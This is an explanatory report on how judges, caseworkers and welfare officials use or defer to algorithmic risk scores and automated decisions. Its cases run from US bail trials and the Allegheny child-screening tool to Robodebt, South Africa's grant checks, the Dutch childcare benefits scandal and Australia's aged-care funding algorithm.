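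The published version of the Virginia study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), reached the same main conclusion. Judges departed from the recommendations systematically, in ways that suggest they had other aims, and the tool did not detectably improve public safety or reduce imprisonment. The influence of a risk assessment also faded in a large Texas county. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2025) used the assessment's overnight introduction to measure its effect. Release without a financial bond rose by 6.5 percent and pretrial detention fell by 8.5 percent, but neither effect lasted beyond two months.

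### The randomised trials in Dane County and Utah

Court commissioners in Dane County decide whether an arrested person can leave on a "signature bond", which requires no payment, or must first deposit cash bail. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, they saw the Public Safety Assessment and its recommendation in a randomly chosen half of first hearings. In one case described by PBS Wisconsin, the prosecution wanted $300 in cash from a man with three pending cases, one of them involving an attack on his fiancée, and the defence asked for a signature bond. The commissioner thought it "a close call" and followed the assessment, which recommended release.

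*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 cases from the trial's interim data. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar trial that some of the same researchers ran in four Utah counties. Utah judges decide from paper files without a hearing. They see the charges, an officer's sworn account of the arrest and any criminal record they look up. In half the cases, they also see the assessment. The percentages below are calculated from the counts and shares in the two papers. "Hidden" means the official decided without seeing the recommendation.

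| | Dane, hidden | Dane, shown | Utah, hidden | Utah, shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official's decision matches the recommendation | 70% | 76% | 42% | 48% |
| Tool recommends release without bail, official is stricter | 15% | 11% | 80% | 72% |
| Tool recommends something stricter, official releases without bail | 57% | 48% | 15% | 16% |

Dane County's commissioners followed the recommendation in about three-quarters of the cases where they saw it, but the "hidden" column shows that they would have made the same decision in most of those cases anyway. Showing the recommendation raised agreement by about 6 percentage points in both Wisconsin and Utah. The commissioners were more lenient than the tool and the Utah judges were much stricter, and both groups largely kept to their own standards.

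Measuring whether the tool improved decisions is harder, because nobody can observe how a person held on bail would have behaved if released without bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues use the random assignment to get around this selective labels problem. In an invented example, commissioners release 750 of 1,000 people with the tool and 750 of 1,000 without it. Of those released, 140 are arrested again in the first group and 150 in the second. Because assignment was random, each group should contain the same number of people who would be arrested if released. The commissioners with the tool must therefore have required bail from ten more of those people and from ten fewer people who would not be arrested. That makes 20 fewer mistakes, although the total in each group remains unknown.

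The real trial showed no significant improvement of this kind. Following the tool in every case would have made decisions worse, mainly because it recommended cash bail for more people who would have stayed out of trouble without it. A language model of the time also classified people less well than the commissioners.

The trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), reached a similar conclusion about actual outcomes. Commissioners who saw the assessment moved modestly towards its recommendations. Among people with a new-arrest score of 5, 45 percent were released on a signature bond when commissioners saw the assessment, compared with 58 percent when they did not, and most of the difference was made up by bail of $500 or less. But 28 percent of people in the group with the assessment committed new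 offences before their cases ended, compared with 27 percent in the other group, a difference that chance could easily explain. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not differ significantly either.

Griffin and colleagues offer two explanations that they consider likely but not certain. First, the scores separated people poorly in Dane County, where people with high scores for missing court missed it only modestly more often than people with low scores. Second, cash bail itself seems to have made little difference to how people behaved. They estimate that only about 5 percent of arrested people would misbehave on a signature bond but behave on cash bail, so even a perfect forecast could not have helped much with the other 95 percent.

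The county did not wait for these results before expanding its use of the assessment. *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019), a county memo, announced that staff would prepare the assessment for all eligible defendants in custody from January 2020. The final report came four years later. Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* notes that commissioners still do not have to follow the assessment's recommendations.

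### State v. Loomis

American states have generally made risk assessments advisory, as the legal scholars Brandon Garrett and John Monahan note in *Judging Risk*. The leading case on what this means is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge referred to his high score on COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that using the score violated due process because the tool's maker kept the formula secret, the score described groups rather than him, and the formula took sex into account.

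The court upheld the sentence. It ruled that a judge may consider such a score along with other evidence but may not use it to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. Reports that contain the scores must carry warnings about the secret formula and the use of group data. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

The court concluded that the score had not been decisive, partly because the sentencing judge said the sentence would have been the same without it. The judge may well have been right, but it is hard for people to know what they would have decided without information they have already seen. The trials in Wisconsin and Utah hid the result from some officials, so they could measure its effect across groups of cases but not in a single case.

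### Tools that staff seldom contradict

Catalonia introduced RisCanvi in its prisons in 2009. Staff answer up to 43 questions about an inmate, and the software computes risk levels for outcomes such as violence in prison and violent reoffending. The levels inform decisions on leave and parole. Staff can change a level if they justify it. But AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that investigates automated decisions, reported in 2021 that staff disagreed with the software in only 3.2 percent of cases.

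Spain's interior ministry has run VioGén since 2007 to protect women from violent partners and former partners. After a complaint, a police officer fills in a questionnaire, and the system computes a risk level, which determines the protection police provide. In the version used until recently, officers could raise the level but not lower it. The Eticas Foundation, a Spanish group that audits algorithms, found in 2022 that officers kept the computed level in 95 percent of cases.

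On these figures, officials overrode the tools in about one case in 30 and one in 20, whereas Kentucky's median judge rejected the default in two cases out of three. The nature of the work may explain much of the gap. A judge is used to personal authority and hears arguments from both sides. A police officer who leaves a woman at "low" can point to the official procedure if something goes wrong, while raising the level creates more work for colleagues. The Spanish rule also barred officers from lowering the level, which removed half of all possible overrides.

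The Spanish and Catalan figures still cannot show how often the software changed an outcome, because there was no comparison group of officials who decided without seeing its results. Officials can also influence RisCanvi and VioGén, because staff enter the answers these tools use, and some of those answers require judgement. A psychologist who thinks an inmate is dangerous may answer accordingly and then agree with the result. Dane County's commissioners cannot influence the Public Safety Assessment in this way, because it takes its facts from court records.

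Low override rates are more worrying where the computed level is wrong and the official has little time. The New York Times, in *An Algorithm Told Police She Was Safe. Then Her Husband Killed Her* (2024), reported on a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom the system had assessed, 55 of them at negligible or low risk. These deaths show that a woman's safety can depend on an officer's willingness to raise the computed level. They do not prove that the predictions were poor, since even an accurate tool will place some future victims in the lower groups if those groups are large. In 2025 the interior ministry introduced VioGén 2, a new version that abolished the lowest category, so every woman in the system is now rated at least low risk.

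### A hotline call in Allegheny County

Child-protection agencies have to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, hotline workers have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since 2016. After a worker records an allegation, the software searches county records on household members, such as earlier reports, time in jail and use of mental health services. For each child, it estimates the probability that the authorities will remove the child from home within two years, and converts this into a score from 1 to 20.

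The worker sees the highest score of any child in the household, reads it alongside the allegation, and recommends whether to "screen in" the report, which means opening an investigation. The score is advisory unless it passes a high threshold, in which case screening in is the default and only a supervisor can override it.

Several value judgements went into this design. The tool predicts whether officials and courts will remove a child from home, and uses that as a proxy for harm to the child. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) cites work by Gerchick and colleagues, who argue that scoring whole households labels some families "risky by association". The data also come partly from earlier contact with public services, so a family that paid for private therapy will not have the same record as one that used the county's clinic.

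A software fault made it possible to test how far workers relied on the score. For a time the tool miscalculated some of its inputs, so workers saw scores that were too high or too low without being told. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues, compared the displayed scores with the correct ones and found that workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong, even if overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The paper also found no sign that workers were more willing to follow the tool for children of one race than another.

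This is good evidence that staff do not simply obey scores. The workers could not see the fault, but they had just listened to the caller and could look up the family's history, so a score that did not fit the story must often have looked odd. Someone who knew only the score and a few facts from a form would have been less likely to notice.

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), by Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues, estimates which reports would have been investigated on the same tool's score alone, and compares them with the reports workers chose to investigate. The gap between Black and white children in the share of reports investigated would have been 20 percentage points using the score alone, but was 9 points with workers deciding. In interviews, workers said they considered the whole situation and made allowances for what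 they thought the tool got wrong.

The county then supplied an updated dataset and its own steps for preparing the data. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeated the calculations and found that the main results held. But the county never let the tool decide alone, so the researchers had to simulate the tool's decisions, and the comparison depends on the threshold they set. A smaller racial gap in screen-in rates also doesn't prove that workers chose the right children, because the rates don't measure which children were in danger.

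A later field experiment, *Better Together?* (2025), compared child-protection decisions with and without access to a risk tool. The tool appeared to reduce disparities in workers' decisions. Access to it lowered the screen-in rate for Black children by an estimated 13 percentage points, and the racial gap narrowed among children with low scores. The estimates are imprecise, and the paper's discussion leaves open whether the result would carry over to places with different families and staff. The result need not conflict with the Allegheny finding that workers and the tool together produced a smaller gap than the tool would have alone. In the experiment, workers with the tool produced a smaller gap than workers without it.

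Other agencies have stopped using such tools. Saxena and Guha cite a 2021 American Civil Liberties Union survey, which found that 26 states had considered predictive analytics in child welfare and 11 were using it. Los Angeles County and Illinois had by then ended their programmes, and Oregon followed in June 2022. Saxena and Guha's own two years of fieldwork at one agency suggest that override rates don't capture the full burden on caseworkers, who had to collect the data the algorithms needed and then do extra work to repair the disruption that unreliable results caused.

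### Accurate predictions and better decisions

Supporters of these tools point out that a formula gives the same score to two people with the same record, while two judges, or one judge on different days, may treat them differently. Formulas have also predicted at least as well as professionals in most comparisons since Meehl's. Stevenson and Doleac cite a 2018 simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues, in which letting an algorithm choose whom to detain before trial could have cut crime by up to 24 percent without increasing the jail population.

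That simulation assumes that the algorithm makes the decision and that the purpose is to prevent crime. Real judges kept the final say and had other aims, as the cases of young offenders in Virginia show. Some of the decisions counted as prediction errors in the simulation may therefore have been deliberate leniency. Risk scores also provide only limited consistency, since the same pair of scores leads to a detention hearing in one place and a monthly office visit in another.

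The predictions are also weak. When Stevenson and Doleac built their own model for Virginia under ideal conditions, it explained less than 3 percent of the variation in reoffending. A weak model can still sort people into groups with clearly different average risks, which helps a county plan how many supervision officers it needs. It is less useful for deciding about one person, and judges may already know much of the information it uses.

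Even a perfect forecast leaves out what the official most needs to know, which is whether an intervention would help. Imai and colleagues divide defendants into four groups according to how they would behave with and without cash bail:

- Safe defendants would stay out of trouble either way.
- Preventable cases would commit an offence if released without bail but not with it.
- Hopeless cases would offend either way.
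- Backlash cases would offend only if the judge imposed bail, for instance because a spell in jail cost them their job.

Suppose two defendants each have a 40 percent chance of arrest if released without bail. Bail would lower the risk to 15 percent for one and leave it unchanged for the other. Both get the same risk score, because the score covers only what happens without bail. A matrix that recommends bail at that score would burden both defendants but lower the risk for only one. Imai and colleagues propose a "triage score" based on the likely results of each available decision, including the wrong of burdening someone needlessly. They set out how to evaluate decisions on this basis but have not built such a score for any court.

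A triage score would be difficult to build. An ordinary risk score requires records of people released without bail, while a triage score also requires establishing how similar people would have fared under each alternative. The Utah researchers could attempt this because they had everything the judges saw, including the officers' statements. Few courts keep such complete records, and judges at live hearings also react to things that nobody writes down.

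Some interventions work well enough that a court needs little prediction to use them. For example, a court can remind everyone of their court dates without deciding who is likely to forget. The guide to the release matrix reports that reminders by letter, telephone or text message can improve court appearance rates by about 30 to 50 percent, and its sample matrices include reminders at every level of release.

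## How did scoring enter decisions on welfare?

A judge or commissioner still looks at the case of a defendant with a high risk score. Benefit claimants mostly deal with an agency through forms and letters, so a computed result can take effect before any official has looked at their case. Welfare agencies use software to compute entitlement, sort claimants into service categories and choose whom to investigate. Each use leaves a different part of the decision to officials.

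Software that computes entitlement applies the benefit rules to a claimant's recorded income and circumstances to work out what the agency owes the claimant, or the claimant owes the agency. Officials handle objections and the claims it can't process. When software sorts claimants into categories, an official still chooses the help, but only from the options for their category. When software selects claims for investigation, an official usually examines each claim and decides the outcome, but has no say in which claims are selected.

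Calculating a welfare entitlement requires only arithmetic and a reliable record of the facts, not a score. Australia's Robodebt scheme involved no prediction, yet it became one of the best-known failures of automated welfare.

### Robodebt and the averaged income

Australia pays income support fortnightly, and the law ties each payment to what the person earned in that fortnight. The tax office's records show what an employer paid someone over a longer period, often a year. From 2015 to 2019, the Department of Human Services compared these records with the earnings people had reported while on benefits. LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* describes how, if the two differed, the department sent the person a letter asking them to disprove the discrepancy or pay. If there was no better evidence, the system spread the employer's total evenly over the period, recalculated each payment and raised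 a debt for the difference.

A hypothetical benefit pays $500 a fortnight, ignores the first $100 of earnings and falls by 50 cents for every dollar above that. A builder and a cleaner each earn $19,500 in a year. The builder earns $1,500 a fortnight until the job ends halfway through the year, then nothing. The cleaner earns $750 a fortnight all year. Both claim the benefit for the second half of the year and report no earnings, but the cleaner is hiding income. Dividing their annual earnings by 26 fortnights gives $750 a fortnight for both.

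| | Builder | Cleaner |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight on benefit | $0 | $750 |
| Averaged earnings per fortnight | $750 | $750 |
| Correct payment | $500 | $175 |
| Payment computed from the average | $175 | $175 |
| Computed debt over 13 fortnights | $4,225 | $4,225 |
| Real debt | $0 | $4,225 |

Averaging gives the right debt for the cleaner and a false one for the builder, who reported everything correctly. Nothing in the annual total distinguishes the two cases. Peter Whiteford, a social policy scholar who analysed the scheme for the official inquiry, argues in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that steady earnings are unlikely for many people who don't work standard full-time hours. Students are one example, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. Whiteford warned about averaging in 2017 but thought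 at the time that the government "can't possibly have done that", according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*.

A payslip would clear the builder, but Robodebt left it to the recipient to find one. Compliance officers used to examine the file, talk to the recipient and use their legal powers to get information from employers before deciding whether a debt existed. Under Robodebt, according to the Royal Commission's account, reposted by Self-Employed Australia, recipients had to contradict the income figure themselves or face a debt and possibly an automatic 10 percent penalty, which would be another $422.50 for the builder. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that people had to track down payslips and bank statements from several years earlier, although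 the department could have compelled employers and banks to produce them. This reversed the usual burden of proof, since an agency that claims money normally has to show that someone owes it.

The department had used averaging before, but the scheme newly allowed a yearly average to be the only basis for deciding what someone had earned in a given fortnight. This was its main legal flaw. The public was criticising the scheme heavily by the end of 2016, but the government continued it until November 2019. In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced every debt based wholly or partly on averaging to zero, according to the summary of *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. When the Federal Court approved the settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. The Royal Commission reported in July 2023 that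 the scheme had produced inaccurate results and broken the Social Security Act's rules on calculating income, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

### Bank deposits as income in South Africa

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 (about $23) a month to people with almost no income. Regulations of April 2022 required people to apply online and in many cases treated the result of automated checks as final. Software looked up applicants in government databases and examined their bank accounts. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley explains in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) that one test was whether an applicant had received any deposit. A loan would count, and so would money that a cousin sent for the applicant to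 pass on to a grandmother, though it was never the applicant's income. As with the builder, whose income came from the wrong fortnight, the calculation worked as designed but used data that did not show what it was taken to show.

Gaffley reports that the grant had 16 million recipients at the start and 5.6 million in 2022, and links the drop to the new process. The regulations also tightened the income test, so the drop doesn't show how many people the software wrongly refused. About 8 million people receive the grant now.

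The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign #PayTheGrants took the government to court in 2023. In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria declared several of the regulations unconstitutional, including those that authorised the bank and database checks. It ordered the government to accept applications in person and to raise the grant and the income threshold in line with living costs. Judge Leonard Twala said the system had an "ulterior purpose" of excluding people (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant system design has ‘ulterior purpose’ to exclude people*).

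The government appealed the High Court's order. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and reserved judgment, and three months later it had still not ruled. Damons (2026) reports in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* that a permanent income support policy is also on hold until the court rules.

At the hearing the applicants called the system broken, citing a 33 percent rate of wrongful exclusion by the databases and saying that the agency rejected 99 percent of appeals, according to allAfrica's *South Africa: SRD Grant Battle Reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (2026). Appeals also fail when the original decisions were right, so the rejection rate alone proves little. But if a third of 1,000 people who appealed had been wrongly excluded, at least 320 or so of them would stay without the grant, because only ten appeals would succeed.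 Both percentages come from one party, and people who appeal may differ from those who give up.

The state's main defence was cost. *Sassa SRD grant* (Nemakonde, 2026) reports the finance minister's argument that the Treasury "can't afford to do more". *South Africa: Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant* (Damons, 2026) reports the Treasury's estimate that expanding the grant as the High Court had ordered would cost up to R139 billion a year. The judges questioned whether people who can't afford a phone should have to apply online. Cost is a serious argument against the order to raise the grant and the threshold. It is a much weaker defence of the bank checks, because a government that wants to spend less can openly set a lower income limit without treating a loan as earnings.

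### Poland's three profiles

Poland used scoring to decide what kind of help unemployed people could get. From May 2014, local employment offices had to assign everyone who registered to one of three profiles. The official aim, described in *Koncepcja profilowania pomocy dla osób bezrobotnych jako nowy instrument poprawy jakości usług* (2015), was to fit the available help to each person's needs.

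A counsellor interviewed the jobseeker and filled in a questionnaire on the computer. The questionnaire and registration data together covered 24 items, including age, disability, place of residence and readiness to work. Each answer carried points, and the total determined the jobseeker's profile. Niklas's *Profiling the unemployed* gives the share of jobseekers in each profile.

| Profile | Share | Help available |
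|---|---|---|
| I | 2% | Mainly job offers and careers advice |
| II | 65% | Nearly everything, including training and work placements |
| III | 33% | A short list, mostly special programmes and social employment |

The form offered only 22 preset answers for a jobseeker's main obstacle to returning to work, which left little room for unusual circumstances. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* reports that counsellors asked open questions and then picked the answer that seemed closest, and that the ministry advised them to hide the list from jobseekers so that nobody could manipulate the system. A jobseeker might mention a sick mother without knowing that the remark would rule them out of a training course.

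Counsellors could change the computed profile but rarely did. AlgorithmWatch reported in 2019 that they questioned fewer than one in 100 results, and Putri and Syahrina's review puts the share below 4 percent. Counsellors had little time for each case, worried about their supervisors' reaction or believed that the computer was more objective. According to Niklas, the rules also made a profile hard to change. Jobseekers often saw their profile as a barrier to particular kinds of help. As with the Spanish and Catalan risk tools, the override rate may understate staff influence, because counsellors chose the answers that produced the profile.

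The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, collected statistics from 100 employment offices and interviewed officials. It called for the criteria to be based in law rather than internal rules, and for a right to appeal against the profile, according to a page by the foundation. The country's human rights commissioner took the scheme to the Constitutional Tribunal, which ruled in 2018 that parliament, not a minister, had to specify which data the offices could use for profiling. The tribunal did not rule that counsellors had lost control. The national audit office had also criticised the profiles as ineffective. Poland dropped them in 2019, after five years of use according to *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zielenska.

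### Austria's algorithm in court

Austria's employment service, the AMS, planned a similar system, AMAS, that used a statistical model instead of a points table. AMAS estimated a jobseeker's chances of finding work from the records of earlier jobseekers. People with at least a 66 percent chance of finding three months' work within seven months formed the high group. Those with less than a 25 percent chance of finding six months' work within two years formed the low group, and everyone else formed the middle group. The AMS wanted to concentrate support on the middle group because it expected the high group to find work anyway and thought expensive courses would help the low group too little.

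In the published version of the model, being a woman lowered the estimated chance. Defenders replied that the labour market does treat women worse, and that a lower score can bring more help. A woman does get more help if her short-term chance drops from 68 to 64 percent, because she moves from the high group to the middle. But if her long-term chance drops from 27 to 23 percent, she moves out of the middle group and loses access to the courses offered to it. Like the courts' risk scores, the model did not account for whether the intervention, here a course, would help.

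The AMS planned to introduce the system nationally at the start of 2021, according to VOL.AT. In August 2020 the data protection authority banned it, because it saw no adequate legal basis and regarded the categories as automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. The AMS replied that its advisers had the final say. According to the VwGH's judgment *Ro 2021/04/0010* (2023), the authority accepted that internal guidelines gave advisers this power, but objected that the guidelines did not bind the AMS and that nobody could check compliance.

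The Federal Administrative Court sided with the AMS in December 2020. The Supreme Administrative Court overturned that decision three years later, two weeks after the CJEU's credit score ruling. According to a summary by IOE, it stressed that the category could play a decisive part in counselling and limit a jobseeker's opportunities. Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco (2025) treat the judgment as an early test case for automated administration. The Federal Administrative Court then reconsidered the case and again ruled for the AMS on 1 September 2025. It held that the system did not make a prohibited automated decision, because advisers had full authority over the decision and could use additional information to override the system.

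Austria's Public Employment Service (AMS) had to delete its algorithm's data in 2020 and the project has ended, as The International's *AMS Wins Legal Battle Over Scrapped Job-Matching Tool* reports. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) nevertheless interprets the ruling as support for continued use. Because the system never ran nationally, the court could examine the advisers' powers and training but not how often they would have used those powers over several years. Polish counsellors could also change a profile.

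### Risk classification in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax administration pays childcare benefit in advance, using parents' own estimates of their income and childcare hours, and settles the account later. Mistakes are inevitable under this system, and from 2013 the administration used a risk classification model to choose which claims to check. Staff trained the model on past applications they had marked correct or incorrect. Each month it scored new applications and changes to existing ones, and officials checked those with the highest scores by hand.

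The Dutch Data Protection Authority reported in 2020 that one of the model's indicators had been whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. It found this unlawful and discriminatory, and in 2021 it fined the tax administration €2.75 million for this and other misuse of nationality data. Amnesty International added in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the officials who checked an application knew only that the parent was a suspect, and were not told why the score was high. An official in that position can't test the reason for the suspicion and can only search the file for something wrong.

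A high score did not by itself take money from anyone. The worst harm came later, as the parliamentary committee report *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice", December 2020) describes. The administration read the law as all or nothing. If a parent received €12,000 towards childcare costing €13,000, and could prove payment of only €500 of the remaining €1,000, the administration would demand the whole €12,000 back, not just the €500 in dispute. If it also decided that the parent had acted with intent or gross negligence, it refused a normal repayment plan. The country's highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing reading until October 2019. The committee concluded that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned in January 2021.

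The model was only one of the ways parents came under investigation. Officials also targeted whole groups of parents because they used the same childcare agency, and the inquiries do not establish how many of the tens of thousands of affected families the model selected. Random selection under the same rules would also have ruined families, whereas under milder rules a needless check would have meant only some annoying paperwork. The model helped determine who bore the risk of ruin, and it shifted that risk towards people without Dutch citizenship. A second parliamentary inquiry, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to People and the Law", 2024), blamed parliament, the government and the courts, and warned that it could happen again.

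### Choosing Universal Credit claims for review

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions runs Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. It checks claims through Targeted Case Reviews, which are meant to find underpayments as well as overpayments and fraud, according to the Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review*. Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) note in *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* that the programme has grown quickly since 2022 and that millions of claimants will go through it in the coming years.

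In November 2026 the department told MPs about a limited live test of machine learning to pick claims for these reviews, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). The department said the software would only help to select cases and staff would make all decisions, but the article also reports researchers' warnings that some claimants could be at a disadvantage. A month earlier, a minister had told Parliament that the department does not use artificial intelligence or machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). Both statements can be true, because a review is not formally a fraud investigation, though the distinction will matter less to claimants who have to send in bank statements and may have to repay money.

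One claimant's experience shows that selection can lead to repeated reviews even if an official decides each one. According to Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026), the department reviewed a 64-year-old woman in Bristol, whom it knew to have a history of suicidal thoughts, from August 2024 to July 2025. Less than three months later it opened another review. It apologised, because it is supposed to leave at least six months between reviews, but restarted that review in March 2026. The next began on 12 November, eight days short of six months after the previous one ended. A complaints body has upheld two of her complaints, and the department has now promised not to review her again.

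There is no evidence that a learned model chose her claim, but her case points to a risk in any such model. Facts that make a claim look unusual, such as income from a lodger, often stay the same after an official has checked them, so the same person can rank near the top again. To prevent this, an office has to add and follow a rule that removes recently checked claims from the list.

### Fraud losses, equal treatment and the final say

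Agencies defend selection software by citing the money they lose. The DWP overpaid £9.5 billion in the year MPs examined in January 2025, though claimants also received £4 billion less than they were entitled to, according to The Stack's *Don't worry about machine learning bias, DWP tells concerned MPs*. The department has committed to gross savings of £14.6 billion by 2031 through its work on fraud, error and debt.

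There is little evidence that learned models contribute much to such savings. For several years the DWP has used one to flag suspicious requests for advances, which are loans to people waiting for their first Universal Credit payment. In a letter to the Public Accounts Committee, the department's top civil servant reported that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years. It had flagged around 7,000 requests that staff then rejected, so it saved no more than about £700 on each. Schofield (2025), in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, credits wider improvements in controls with preventing much more fraud. He also says that the department does not check a random sample of advances, and so cannot say exactly how many are fraudulent. It therefore can't tell how many fraudulent requests the model misses either. In Australia, the Royal Commission estimated that running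 and undoing Robodebt cost the government over A$500 million more than the scheme brought in.

A second defence is that software treats everyone alike. Robodebt did apply one formula to everybody, which is why the builder and the cleaner got the same debt. The Dutch model used citizenship as an indicator, so it did not treat everyone alike. The British record is less clear. In an answer republished by Parallel Parliament, the DWP said its checks for bias had found no cause for concern. But Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems, says committee* reports that the advances system discriminated against older people, disabled people and people of certain nationalities. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* likewise finds statistically significant disparities in the department's own analyses. The department has since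 promised to publish more about bias in its systems.

A model that flags one group more often than another isn't necessarily unfair, because groups can differ in how often their claims contain errors. Comparing what officials find when they check each group's flagged claims helps show whether it is. If 20 of every 100 flagged claims from younger people turn out to be fraudulent, but only 10 of every 100 from older people, the model is flagging older people on weaker grounds. This comparison can mislead, however, if officials look harder at some groups than at others.

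The defence that staff make the final decision is much stronger for some systems than for others. It hardly applies to Robodebt, where a debt could arise without an official examining the case. In Poland, counsellors formally had the final say but left almost every profile unchanged. Dutch officials examined the files without knowing what they were supposed to look for. The DWP's claim is more credible because staff reviewed flagged requests for advances before rejecting any, but the number of flagged requests they approved is missing. If staff rejected 7,000 of 8,000 flagged requests, they overrode the model in one case out of eight. If they rejected 7,000 of 70,000, they overrode it in nine cases out of ten, and 63,000 people with legitimate requests had to wait for money they needed to live on.

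## What happens when officials may not change the result? Aged care in Australia

British benefits staff may reject a flagged request, and Polish counsellors could change a jobseeker's profile, though they seldom did. In Australian home care, the officials who sign funding decisions lost that freedom on 1 November 2025, when a new Aged Care Act and the Support at Home programme took effect. An assessor interviews an older person and enters the answers into a digital questionnaire, the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). An algorithm converts the answers into a funding classification that the assessor must accept.

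The rules forbid officials from overriding the software's result for ongoing home support, so the software determines the outcome. The dispute is about how often that outcome is wrong and who should be able to correct it.

### From an interview to a funding level

Officials told a Senate inquiry in 2026 that an assessment can take up to three hours if someone has complex needs, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. About 24 percent of assessments take place by telephone. The assessor asks about health, mobility and living circumstances and, where relevant, uses one or more of 11 clinically validated tests and questionnaires.

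The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), a set of papers released under freedom of information law, describes three layers in the algorithm:

- the person's functional abilities, meaning what they can do for themselves
- how well the help they already have meets their needs
- "compounding factors", which make their situation more complex than that of others with similar abilities and help

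The result is one of eight Support at Home levels, a place in a separate programme for more basic help, or a finding that the person is not eligible for ongoing home support.

In a hypothetical example, two widowers both need help to shower and neither gets any, so their abilities and unmet needs look the same, but one also has memory loss. If the algorithm treats memory loss as a compounding factor, a regression equation gives it a numerical weight, which can lift him to a higher level. The Aged Care Rules 2025 set out how to assess abilities and existing help, but an official noted in an October 2025 email that they do not specify the equations. A family therefore could not have recalculated the level from the Rules, even if they had every assessment answer.

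AAP's *Labor backs down on irreversible age care algorithm* reports that the aged care minister, Sam Rae, told parliament there is "no artificial intelligence in our aged care assessment system". The statement is defensible, since most people would probably not call regression equations artificial intelligence. But it does not address the complaint that assessors cannot change the result, a complaint that would apply equally if the software contained only written rules.

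Assessors can also type free-text notes, which the algorithm does not use. They might write that a client is losing strength week by week, but that decline affects the funding level only if one of the set questions captures it. Officials told the inquiry that the notes are still useful because assessors use them to write the client's support plan. But the plan has to fit the funding the algorithm has already set.

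An assessment delegate then signs the decision. Senator David Pocock asked the department what the delegate's purpose was. Julia Atkinson, an assistant secretary there, answered that the delegate checks whether the assessor has filled in the tool properly. In her account, the human decision is to run the algorithm and confirm that the answers accurately describe the person being assessed.

Assessors therefore keep some influence through the answers, as prison staff in Catalonia do. If an assessor made a mistake, a delegate can ask for a correction within 42 days. An assessor who expects a low result could also describe a client as frailer than they are, though there are no figures on whether this happens. The *Meeting Communique* (2026) of the Council of Elders, a government advisory body, reports that inconsistent training leads to differing assessments. The formula gives the same result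 whenever the answers are the same, but two assessors may record different answers about the same person.

### The override that disappeared

Developers began prototyping the tool in 2020. Flinders University oversaw a small trial in 2022 in which assessors interviewed actors playing older people and could override the tool's result. According to HelloCare (2025), an aged care news site, a guide for assessors still let them accept or adjust the tool's results and add their own recommendations as late as May 2025, and the software had buttons for this.

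By the start date, the instructions had changed. On the eve of the launch, managers at the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing prepared talking points for phone calls to assessment organisations. If the tool returned level 5 for ongoing support, the assessor was to accept that level. Assessors could still override the tool to recommend residential care or certain short-term services, such as end-of-life care. The department made no exception for First Nations people, but it advised assessors to consider culturally appropriate instruments.

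The override button stayed in the software, which prompts anyone who uses the button to give a reason. The department planned to monitor overrides and raise improper ones with assessment organisations as part of managing their contracts. It promised a "supportive and educational approach" while staff adjusted.

### Why the government removed it

Greg Pugh, a senior official in the department, told the Senate inquiry that the government made the decision through the normal budget process for 2024–25. That budget came out in May 2024. If Pugh is right, the May 2025 guide described a power that the government had decided to abolish at least a year earlier.

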